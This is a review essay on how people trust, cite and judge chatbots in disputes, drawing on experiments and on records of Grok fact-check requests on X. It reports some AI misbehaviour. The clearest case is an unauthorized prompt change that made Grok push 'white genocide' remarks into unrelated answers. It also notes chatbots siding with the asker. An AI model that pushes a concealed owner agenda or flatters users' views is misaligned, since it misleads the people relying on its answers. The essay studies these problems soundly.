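People may also think a chatbot is fair because it agrees with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students each talked with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5 about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot gave an argument for each side, another always agreed with the student, and the third always disagreed. The students then rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7 on questions that included whether its advice seemed objective and free of a hidden agenda.

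| Chatbot | Trust | Students who changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Always agreed | 5.17 | 33% |
| Always disagreed | 4.56 | 59% |

Students trusted the balanced chatbot much more than the one that disagreed with them (a gap of about d = 1.3). Lack of balance can't be the whole reason, because the chatbot that always agreed was just as one-sided, and students trusted it almost as much as the balanced one. Their trust seems to have depended more on whether the chatbot took their side than on whether it covered both sides.

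A chatbot screenshot cited in an argument supports the citer's view and contradicts the opponent's, so the citer may sincerely see the chatbot as neutral while the opponent just as sincerely sees it as biased.

The opponent might still be influenced by the chatbot's answer, because the least trusted chatbot changed the most minds. This result is less certain because each group had fewer than 30 students, and the difference between the chatbot that always agreed and the one that always disagreed was not statistically significant. Students who went from a clear opinion to none also counted as having changed their minds. The chatbot that always disagreed switched sides when a student did, which made it seem unreliable to a couple of students.

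A chatbot's neutrality is hard to judge from a private conversation. One participant in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues had seen people use AI to justify their actions and welcomed this chatbot's "more objective standpoint", because it had not immediately taken the user's side. But the participant could not see what the chatbot would have told the other person in the conflict.

In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people who were only reading. They built Civilbot, a chatbot that answers hate speech, and recruited members of online communities who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet. Each participant read eight hateful posts with Civilbot's replies, which varied in tone, in whether they asked a question, and in whether they appealed to reason or feeling.

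Participants generally found Civilbot credible and took its replies as a sign of what the community accepts. But they thought its reasoning was shallow, which made it less persuasive. Replies that appealed to reason did better, especially in a friendly tone. Some participants felt a good reply had spoken for them. Poor replies discouraged some from joining in and annoyed others so much that they wanted to step in.

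These participants already agreed with Civilbot about hate speech, so it had little room to change their minds and they had little reason to suspect it of bias. Its credibility still did not make up for weak arguments. The F# screenshot will probably also need a good argument to persuade onlookers, even if they all think ChatGPT is impartial.

### The political slant that readers notice

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and showed them in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Both Democrats and Republicans judged that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

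*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) compares how slanted readers found different companies' models. Readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a perceived lean four times that of Google's. Average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Readers saw one answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. It argued that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

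xAI's models came second for left-leaning slant, among readers of both parties, although Musk advertises Grok as the chatbot least influenced by liberal dogma. A chatbot's name can therefore create a different impression from its text, which may be why Republicans and Democrats differed over fact-checks that carried Grok's name.

The survey asked people to compare two answers for slant, whereas an onlooker usually sees one answer and may not think about slant at all. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ. Hall also points out that people can see slant in a correct answer and none in an incorrect one.

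When the researchers also told some models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers better and less biased, and were more willing to trust them. These answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex". A company can therefore make a chatbot seem more neutral by adding an instruction, whether or not its answers become more accurate.

### Trust among users and in the whole population

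Pollsters studying trust usually ask people whether chatbots are accurate, not whether they are neutral. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 how much they trusted information from chatbots and five other sources. Each person answered questions on two of six topics.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
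|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On every topic, more people trusted experts and online search than chatbots. Friends and family also ranked above chatbots, except on climate change. Chatbots ranked above newspapers and television and far above social media. It isn't clear which rating applies to a screenshot of a chatbot's answer in a thread, because onlookers see it on social media, posted by someone who may or may not be a friend.

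Compared with other people, those who used a chatbot at least once a week had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting one, depending on the topic. Using chatbots may build trust, but people who distrust them also have less reason to use them.

This gap matters for the percentages in the table because about 68% of the sample were regular users. In a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, only 35% of people used a chatbot weekly. Enock and Margetts, who cite that survey, acknowledge that their own participants came from an online survey platform and were probably more familiar with such tools than the general public.

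The overall figure of 63% for trust in chatbots on elections could be lower in a population with a smaller share of regular users. If regular users' odds of trusting chatbots are four times other people's, the 63% figure implies that roughly 74% of regular users and 41% of everyone else trust them. In a population with 35% regular users, the overall figure would then be about 52%. Someone who posts a screenshot of a chatbot's answer on a programming forum, where most readers presumably use chatbots, can therefore expect a more trusting audience than someone who posts a similar one in a village Facebook group.

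People further to the right were slightly more likely to trust chatbots about elections, which is not what one might expect from the American survey of slant. British respondents may see less slant, or they may think a chatbot leans left and still trust it more than the alternatives.

### When an owner changes the instructions

A chatbot that seems neutral one day may have different instructions the next. By May 2025, people on X had been asking Grok to settle their arguments for months, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. For several hours on May 14, it answered many unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone who asked about a baseball player's salary got a discussion of that claim and of an anti-apartheid song.

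xAI announced the next day that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person responsible. Musk often shares claims that white South Africans face disproportionate violence and discrimination, but Platformer had no evidence that he made the change. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to monitor the answers around the clock.

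People noticed the change because the answers were obviously off topic. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, a slanted answer would have looked like an ordinary one. Asking again would not have exposed the slant, because Grok had the same instruction for every user.

Platformer quotes the writer Max Read, who argues that an AI whose owner can control it deserves the same suspicion as a newspaper or cable channel. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that without better ways to measure bias, technology executives across the industry are left to decide which way their models lean.

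### Whether a chatbot can be a fair referee

The case for using a chatbot as a referee is that it has no stake in the dispute. ChatGPT gains nothing if F# wins and has no ties to anyone on the forum, whereas a human who knew enough to judge would probably have a favourite language and might know one of the programmers. The experiments give this view some support, since an AI label worked on Republicans when a human fact-checker's label did not.

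But a source with no stake can still be biased. A chatbot's bias can come from its training data, its maker or the person who asks the question. Programmers have written far more about C# than about F#, so a model's training data probably contains more praise and more working code for C#. The maker matters less here because both languages come from Microsoft, though Microsoft's own chatbot might be biased in a dispute between C# and Java.

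Onlookers can allow for a chatbot's lean if they know about it and it stays the same. Suppose, using made-up rates, that a left-leaning chatbot endorses claims that help the left 90% of the time if they are true and 50% if they are false, and claims that help the right 50% of the time if they are true and 10% if they are false. Its endorsement of a left-wing claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and raises a 50% belief to 64%. Its endorsement of a right-wing claim has a ratio of 5 and raises the same belief to 83%. An endorsement that goes against the chatbot's lean is therefore stronger evidence than one from a source with no lean, and a conservative who cites a left-leaning chatbot in support of a conservative claim has a fairly good argument.

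A chatbot's bias towards the person asking is harder for onlookers to correct for, because its size depends on a conversation they usually can't see. This bias also rarely leads to an answer that goes against the person citing the chatbot, who would be unlikely to post one anyway.

A chatbot is therefore most useful as a referee when both sides have agreed on the question and the dispute doesn't involve its owner's interests or politics. The two programmers could open a new chat with no saved settings, paste in both arguments as the work of strangers, and ask which is stronger. This would hide the user's opinion from the chatbot, but the answer could still reflect a bias in its training data or its maker's instructions.

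## How people judge the person who relies on AI

People in an argument rarely agree beforehand on who or what will settle it. Usually one of them cites a chatbot without asking the other, and onlookers then judge that person as well as the answer. If they decide that the person is lazy or doesn't understand the subject, the screenshot may hurt that person more than the answer helps.

### Lazier and less competent

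In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people on how others judge employees who use AI. Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that the idea came from employees who hesitated to use generative AI because of how it would look, even when they had no complaint about its output.

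The researchers' earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three of the experiments. In the first, 497 people imagined getting help from AI or from a tool without AI and said how they expected others to see them. Those who imagined using AI expected to look lazier, less diligent and less competent. In the second, 1,203 people judged employees who had used AI, had other help or had no help. They rated the AI users worst on the same qualities, below even those who had other help, so the lower ratings weren't simply a reaction to needing help.

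The third experiment was a hiring task that gave its 1,746 participants an incentive to choose honestly. Participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire AI users. Someone who cites a chatbot might therefore expect more tolerance from readers who also use chatbots.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

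Part of that 9% penalty may be reasonable, because code that an AI helped write is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill, even if it runs just as well. Similarly, onlookers learn little from a correct ChatGPT answer about whether the person who posted it understands F#, though the answer is still correct. A penalty that depends on the engineer's sex is much harder to defend.

The task also matters. In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people criticise the use of AI far less for practical jobs, such as writing code or organising schedules, than for social tasks. Everett explains this by saying that using AI for a social task suggests that the person cares less about it, as well as having put in less effort. If this carries over to cited answers, people should judge someone less harshly for citing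 a chatbot in an argument about a compiler than in one about a friendship.

### Trust after a disclosure

Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who did not. The experiments covered supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results:

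| Who disclosed using AI | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people see using AI as an accepted way to do the job. Neither rephrasing the disclosure nor familiarity with AI removed the effect. The familiarity result is hard to square with the hiring task, in which only people who didn't use AI acted on their doubts. But one measured trust and the other measured hiring decisions, and someone may trust an AI user a little less and still hire them.

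Schilke and Reimann warn in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that people lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it. A citer who pastes a chatbot's words without naming the source takes that risk, even though the experiments on health answers suggested that doing so is safer. Schilke and Reimann leave open whether the loss of trust will shrink as AI becomes more common.

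How much a person discloses about their AI use may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers trusted news articles less when a detailed statement described how AI had been used, but not when the statement was one line long. Both statements made readers check the sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. About two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed version.

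An honest citer who gives a full account of the prompts and attempts might therefore look less trustworthy than one who just says "I asked ChatGPT". But the news disclosures described an AI's part in writing an article. Readers could react quite differently to a list of prompts, because it also shows that the citer has nothing to hide.

### An email "edited by ChatGPT"

Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, measured how such a disclosure affects an argument. They recruited 308 professionals and analysed the answers of 232, after removing people who left questions blank, failed attention checks or began with complete certainty. Participants read four email exchanges in which one employee of an imaginary London marketing agency asks another for advice. Before and after each exchange, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the employee who asked was to follow the advice.

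Humans wrote all the emails, but for half the participants, the adviser's emails ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)". The researchers also varied whether the adviser was reliable and whether the argument rested on evidence or on personal opinion. A reliable adviser raised the rating by 20.9 points more than an unreliable one, and an argument based on evidence raised it by 18.7 points more than one based on opinion. The note about ChatGPT lowered it by 7.2 points.

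On these figures, a trusted colleague who admits to using ChatGPT still scores almost 14 points higher than an untrusted one who writes unaided. The penalty also varied with the reader's attitude to AI. Among people who saw the note, persuasion was 4.7 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of positive attitudes to AI.

The researchers compared the ratings with a Bayesian model, which uses likelihood ratios but allows for doubt about the sender and the argument. In a simplified example with invented numbers and no doubt about the argument, a reliable colleague recommends a supplier 90% of the time if it is good and 30% if it is bad. An unreliable colleague recommends it half the time either way. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the supplier is good, and is 80% sure that the colleague is reliable, should raise that chance to 71% after a recommendation.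 If the note about ChatGPT makes them 50% sure that the colleague is reliable, they should raise it only to 64%.

If the note worked by casting doubt on the sender like this, it would hurt trusted senders most. For a colleague the reader thought only 20% likely to be reliable, a proportionate cut would be about 2 points instead of 7. Karabelnicoff and Madsen found no sign that the cut varied with how much the reader trusted the sender, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

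The model's predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in the final ratings, with or without the note. This fit supports the claim that people still weighed the sender and the argument sensibly after reading the note. It doesn't show whether they were right to deduct 7 points, because the formula has no term for ChatGPT and this measure of fit stays the same if every rating falls by an equal amount.

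Participants judged other people's correspondence, so their position was close to an onlooker's. But they were predicting someone else's decision, as in the dialogues about Robert and his stomach pills.

### A writing aid and a witness

In most of these experiments, AI did some of the person's own work, such as editing an email, grading papers or writing code, whereas someone who cites a chatbot in an argument uses it to support a claim. Onlookers might not see this as lazy, since people who look something up usually seem careful. But they might be more likely to see it as lazy if they think the person has let a chatbot argue for them. Some forums ban chatbot answers.

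An experiment on doctors more closely resembles citing AI to support a claim. In Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, participants discussed mental health with a chatbot presented as a human doctor, which consulted an AI system for a second opinion. When the AI agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier.

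So consulting an AI could help or hurt, depending on its answer. Someone citing an AI in an argument can show only the answers that agree with them, which the doctor in this experiment could not do. Patients also have little reason to suspect that a doctor consulted an AI to win an argument.

Agreement in a particular case may not make up for a general reputation for using AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They judged doctors who said they used AI to be less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effects were stronger among younger participants, which gives little reason to expect the penalty to disappear with the next generation.

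### Corrections that drew no insults

People who involve Grok when correcting false claims on X may face fewer personal attacks than those who use their own words. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) examined 100 corrective replies, half in the user's own words and half involving Grok. The false claims were about elections, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had received at least one personal attack, such as an insult or a remark about the user's intelligence, compared with none of the 50 that involved Grok.

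The gap is too wide to be due to chance. Even in a sample of only 50, finding no attacks makes a true rate above about 7% unlikely. But Caramancion sampled existing replies, whose writers had chosen whether to use Grok. People who use Grok may be more polite or pick calmer threads. Caramancion accepts that differences in tone or audience could have contributed.

How the two groups were selected is a bigger problem. The Grok group included replies that only asked Grok whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than saying "you're wrong". Every correction also needed at least one reply to enter the sample, and the stated rules don't exclude Grok's own answer to the user who tagged it. Some of the 50 Grok corrections may therefore have drawn no human response, while a correction in a user's own words would normally need one to qualify.

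The same rule inflates the 72% figure. If half of all human corrections get no reply, 36% would attract an attack. Readers may also have directed their anger at Grok, and insults to Grok did not count. Caramancion doesn't mention a second person who checked the coding, and whoever coded the replies could see from the text which ones involved Grok.

Even if using Grok does prevent attacks, the correction may not be persuasive. Caramancion did not measure beliefs, and a correction that everyone ignores also draws no insults. People can privately think less of someone for citing Grok, which would make these results compatible with those from the workplace. The practical benefit may be that people post corrections they would otherwise withhold for fear of abuse.

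### Clients and patients who have asked a chatbot

Some professionals react negatively to people who have consulted a chatbot. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments by Spassova and Palmeira, each with roughly 180 to 300 participants. Participants imagined that they had advised a client who then sought a second opinion from an AI or from another human. They were less motivated to work with the client who had consulted the AI, and rated that client as less competent and less warm. The reaction persisted when the client had used AI only for background information.

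In Monash University's *Revealed*, Spassova explains that advisers think AI is far inferior to themselves, so a client who compares them to it seems to insult them. She advises clients not to mention AI. But only the first experiment used people with real experience as advisers. In one of the others, participants played a travel agent who had spent an hour with a client who then booked through an AI. Losing the sale probably made the comparison more offensive.

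In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 58.2% of the 524 people who had discussed AI information about their symptoms with a doctor described the doctor's response as collaborative, 24.4% as neutral, and 8.4% as dismissive or defensive. These figures may overstate how well doctors react, because patients who expected a bad reaction may have kept quiet and a doctor can be polite while privately annoyed.

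Many doctors find visits harder when the patient has used AI for health information. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia through social media, of whom 262 had recently seen such a patient. Among those 262, 79.4% reported spending more time on these patients and 65.7% found their decisions more challenging, but 55.3% took the information into account.

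The best evidence on what professionals then do comes from a month-long field experiment at a large public hospital in China. Across more than 10,000 outpatient visits, Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot advised caution about medicines, attaching warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time.

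The doctors' decisions changed in the same direction. Offering patients the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If the offer had no effect on patients who didn't use it, using the chatbot lowered the prescription rate by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17) and raised the testing rate by about 16 points.

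These changes came mostly from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, and were largely absent among doctors who stressed their own authority. Doctors found the patients with access easier to communicate with and clearer about their symptoms, but less compliant. The patients themselves were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The surveys were small, and several of these estimates are imprecise.

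Chen and colleagues did not record whether patients quoted the chatbot. Many may have asked for a test or questioned a prescription without the doctor ever knowing that a chatbot had prompted them. The experiment shows that a chatbot's advice can influence an expert's decision through a layperson, but it can't separate the argument's effect from the effect of the doctor's opinion of someone who cites a chatbot.

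*Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch et al., 2026) describes a registered experiment that could show whether doctors react to a patient's use of AI or to the patient bringing any diagnosis at all. Simulated patients consult real doctors online and mention a diagnosis from an AI, a diagnosis from a friend of a friend, or none. Similar reactions to the two diagnoses would suggest that the source doesn't matter to the doctors. The researchers planned to include between 288 and 960 doctors and to measure the quality of their decisions and any hesitation, but the registration contains no results.

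## What records from X show about chatbots called into disputes

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the question, the answer and the readers. On X, they can study real disputes, in which users ask their own questions and argue over the answers in public. But nobody assigns these users to groups at random, so the records show what people do with a chatbot much better than how its answers affect them.

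### How a user calls a chatbot into a thread

A post that tags Grok may say only "@grok is this true?" or contain just the tag, so Grok has to infer the question from the thread. Perplexity's account works in much the same way.

From August to November 2025, an average of about 23,000 posts an hour mentioned Grok, or almost four million a week, and Grok answered roughly 62% of them (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, *Grok in the Wild*, 2026). The answers often arrive while the argument is still going on. The median wait was 2.7 minutes in Bobek and colleagues' sample, collected in spring 2025, and 59 seconds in Wack and Warren's, from early 2026. Wack and Warren add that X has since begun to limit answers to paying subscribers at busy times.

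People usually call Grok into a conversation that somebody else started. Replies in existing threads made up 80% of the requests that Bobek and colleagues collected and 94% of those in Mei and colleagues' English sample.

Questions to Grok and its replies are both public posts on X, so a researcher can trace a reply back to the question and then to the post that prompted the question. Indicator, a news site, runs a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests for a Grok fact-check. Only OpenAI could build a similar dashboard for private ChatGPT conversations.

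Records on X aren't permanent. When Mei and colleagues looked up Grok's replies again after 48 hours, they found only 85% of them. They checked some of the missing replies by hand, and in most cases the reply had disappeared because the user had deleted the question. Someone who calls Grok into an argument and dislikes its answer can therefore remove it from X, though a screenshot would preserve it. Mei and colleagues don't report whether people delete unfavourable answers more often than favourable ones. Researchers could find out by saving each reply as soon as it appears and comparing those that later disappear with those that stay.

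### Who asks for fact-checks

Renault and colleagues counted English-language fact-check requests made to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. Their total has changed between versions of the paper. Indicator reported an early count of almost 1.4 million, and the February 2026 version had 1,671,841. The latest version, from September 2026, has 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren.

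In the February version, these requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues found a larger share for Grok, 17.8%, and Mei and colleagues found 21.7%. Both teams used a language model to classify each exchange, in context, by what the user wanted, which probably catches requests that a narrower definition would miss. The samples also cover different months and languages.

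The two bots appeal to different parties, though each has many users from both. Rand, one of the paper's authors, wrote in a thread summarising the February version that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. These are relative rates, not shares of users. If X had equal numbers of active Republicans and Democrats, about 61% of Grok's partisan users would be Republicans and about 54% of Perplexity's would be Democrats.

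Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask a chatbot about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to be the target of a request. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often, including Grok, which Republicans favour. If Republicans write more of the widely read posts on X, that could explain part of the difference in targeting, because those posts would attract more questions even if nobody singled out Republicans.

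In other ways the people who call on Grok seem fairly ordinary for X. Half of those in Mei and colleagues' sample had 184 followers or fewer, and about 80% had no verified account. Most had been on the platform for years.

### How often the bots agree

Two people arguing on X can each tag a different bot. In the February version of Renault and colleagues' paper, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and disagreed mildly on about a third. For the remaining 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so a user who disliked one bot's verdict could have got the opposite verdict by tagging the other.

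Wack and Warren found much closer agreement between bots than Renault and colleagues did. They had a Perplexity model check a sample of claims that Grok had already judged. Among the claims it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Most of the gap between the two studies arises because these percentages exclude every claim for which either bot gave no clear answer. If Renault and colleagues' figures also exclude milder disagreements, the bots in their study gave opposite verdicts on at least a fifth of the remaining posts, compared with 16% to 20% in Wack and Warren's check.

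Renault and colleagues also hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts. The results changed between versions here as well.

| Version | Posts | Grok agreed with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In February, Grok's replies on X agreed with the professionals significantly less often than the professionals agreed with one another. In the September results, the gap was only 1.4 points, too small to mean much with 188 posts. Some of the improvement may come from which Grok the researchers tested. In February, the versions they accessed through xAI's API did better than the account on X, and the September figure is for the Grok 3 model.

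The professionals disagreed with one another about four times in ten, so many of these posts must have been hard to rate. Grok isn't necessarily wrong when it contradicts one fact-checker. But equal rates of agreement don't show that Grok makes the same mistakes as a professional or does equally well on every kind of claim. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the June 2025 war and found inaccurate and conflicting verifications, as one might expect with breaking news.

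### What people want from the bot

Mei and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to classify 41,735 English exchanges with Grok by use, allowing more than one use per exchange. Requests for general information were involved in 51.0% of the exchanges and fact-checking in 21.7%. Users wanted support for their own argument in 18.9% and debated with Grok in 13.5%.

The researchers then assigned each exchange one of ten roles, based on what the user seemed to expect from Grok. Three of the roles involve a dispute over what is true, and these account for 42.8% of exchanges.

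| Role | Share | What the user does | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth arbiter | 11.2% | Asks Grok to settle a disputed claim | Asking whether Donald Trump had died in office, as a rumour claimed |
| Advocate | 19.4% | Asks Grok to support the user's side | Opening a question with "am I not right that" |
| Adversary | 12.2% | Argues against Grok's position | Correcting Grok about a recent event |

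People who wanted Grok to take their side outnumbered those who wanted it to settle the dispute by about 17 to 10. The exact ratio is uncertain, because even the human coders sometimes disagreed about whether a user wanted information or support for an argument. Still, users asked Grok to fact-check almost twice as often (21.7%) as they treated it as an arbiter (11.2%), which suggests that many who asked it to check a claim had already taken a side.

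The advocate role was most common among users who describe themselves in political terms. It accounted for 30.5% of exchanges among users whose profiles expressed patriotism or conservatism, and 31.4% in a group the researchers labelled "political identity conflicts". The patriotic or conservative users also argued with Grok more than most, in 16.9% of their exchanges.

In some of the adversary exchanges, Grok's answer supported one user, and the others began arguing with Grok. If opponents direct their anger at the chatbot, that may help explain why Caramancion found no personal attacks on people who had involved Grok in a correction. Other users dismissed Grok altogether, either as a mouthpiece for Elon Musk or as controlled by the left and the mainstream media.

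Bobek and colleagues assigned a single purpose to each of their 169,137 requests, which were in many languages, and classed 12.5% as debate. The share was 18.6% among people who appeared in the sample more than once and 10.3% among those who appeared once. People who appeared once were more likely to want a claim verified (20.2% against 15.0%). People may first try Grok as a reference work and later learn to use it in arguments. The same pattern could also arise within a single thread, because anyone who disputes Grok's first answer becomes a repeat user.

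The category is also broad, covering both requests for supporting arguments and questions like whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. The sample contains only some of Grok's replies, so a frequent user may appear in it just once. The reported share of users who asked only one question, 76.8%, is therefore probably too high.

For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. They conclude that users often treat Grok as an authoritative arbiter in political disputes. The largest topics included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. In one thread, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates Grok would choose on competence and credibility, and Grok narrowly favored Peter Obi. This evidence consists of common topics and selected threads, so it doesn't show how often people want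 a ruling, and Mei and colleagues' 11.2% is a better guide to that.

### Steering the answer in public

Some users lead Grok to a conclusion step by step. One asked it to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it was relevant to the people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Another repeatedly asked for lists of ten anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19 and built an argument from them.

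In a conversation about Turkey from Migliarini and colleagues' collection, Grok's answer changed considerably as the user asked more questions. The user first asked why Musk was supporting the Turkish government by silencing the opposition. Grok replied that Musk was not directly supporting it, but that X had obeyed legal demands to block 126 accounts. The user then asked how two of the people affected had threatened national security, and finally why X restricted the accounts if it thought the crackdown might be political, and whether X was against freedom. Grok answered that the company's compliance "aligns with Erdogan's censorship goals".

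The first and last answers are consistent, since a company can serve a government's aims without supporting that government. But a critic of Musk would find a screenshot of the last answer much more useful than one of the first. The whole thread shows how the user got the last answer.

Mei and colleagues noticed little sycophancy in the exchanges they read. Grok often defended its position with phrases like "I stand by the facts", though it apologised and changed its answer when it found a mistake. This finding is hard to compare with the tests in which chatbots gave way to a user's opinion, because a thread on X contains only one version of each exchange. If Grok agrees with a leading question, the thread doesn't show whether it would have agreed with a neutral one.

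Some users quote one of Grok's earlier posts instead of asking it a question. This is an easy form of selective harvesting, because Grok has posted millions of public replies and a user can search for a favorable one that someone else obtained. The user can then truthfully say that they didn't ask Grok anything. To judge the quoted reply, an onlooker would need to know what question produced it and whether Grok has answered similar questions differently.

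Leading questions were especially common in a small study of Portugal's May 2025 election. Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues (2026), in *'Grok, is this true?'*, read 525 replies in which people called on Grok under posts by parties and their leaders, and sorted the replies by what the user seemed to intend.

| Apparent intention | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Innuendo | 47.2% |
| Accusing a politician of misconduct | 15.8% |
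| Stereotyping an ideology | 14.9% |
| Seeking knowledge | 12.8% |
| Asking about polls and results | 6.3% |
| Joking | 3.0% |

Only five of the 525 supported the politician or party. In one pattern, which Paisana and colleagues call "opinion validation", the user asks a question hoping Grok will confirm what they already think. In another, "argumentation by proxy", the user gets Grok to make the accusation. One person asked it to reply with only the name of the most dishonest politician in Portugal. Others told it to explain to a party leader why a policy didn't work, using examples from a country the users had chosen.

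The researchers think people look for a chatbot to make their claims for them so that they can avoid responsibility for extreme statements, though they inferred this motive from the wording and did not interview anyone. If they are right, this is the reverse of what philosophers of testimony recommend, which is that a person should take responsibility for a machine's claim before anyone relies on it.

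Innuendo, the largest category at 47.2%, is also the least certain. The coders used it whenever they could not determine a reply's tone, so it includes replies that may not have been innuendo. In one example, a user asks which group owns the newspaper that a politician writes for, which could be a hint about corruption or simple curiosity. The coders' initial agreement on tone was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual standard of 0.80, although they later discussed the difficult cases.

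People's reasons for calling on Grok also depended on whose post they were answering. Under posts by André Ventura, who leads the right-wing populist party Chega, 24.4% of the calls sought knowledge, compared with none of the 41 under posts by the Socialist leader Pedro Nuno Santos. The share of calls that seek knowledge on X as a whole could therefore be very different from the share in any one part of the site.

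### What Grok answers when the question is neutral

Wack and Warren's data are useful because their search picked up only requests with standard phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". Few of these phrases favour either answer, though people can still use them to mock a post. The researchers coded 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or containing no real question.

Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Excluding the insincere requests raises this share to 53.2%. Counting every request separately lowers it to 46.9%, because people asked more often about some of the posts Grok judged false. The share varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and the environment.

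If most people who ask Grok about a post doubt it, as Wack and Warren assume, Grok's clear verdicts go against them about as often as they support them. Someone who calls on Grok to expose a post they think is false therefore risks being contradicted in public. This gives a live reply to a neutral question an advantage over a screenshot as evidence, because the user had to ask publicly before seeing the answer, and the opponent could see an unfavourable one. A reply to a leading question has less of this advantage, and Wack and Warren's figures don't cover leading questions.

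The 51.4% is the share of questioned posts that Grok judged to be true, not the share that actually were, and most of Grok's answers came without a source that a reader could check. When Wack and Warren used Perplexity's verdicts on a sample instead, their estimate was 50.2%. The similar result is some reassurance but not proof, because two chatbots can make the same mistake.

Onlookers often have no other fact-check to compare with Grok's. X's Community Notes appear under a post only if contributors who usually disagree rate them helpful. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, only 3.3% displayed a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. X's rules prevent notes that confirm a post from appearing, so a person whose true post is attacked may have only the chatbot to cite.

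Grok may even be reducing the number of Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou projected participation in the program without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Other changes on X at the time could also have contributed.

### How many people see the answer

Few people see most of Grok's public replies. Mei and colleagues checked the replies in their sample after 48 hours and found that half had 20 views or fewer, about three-quarters had no likes, and more than half had no replies. The posts that started these threads had a median of 39,304 views. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, Grok's replies had a median of 44 views and zero likes.

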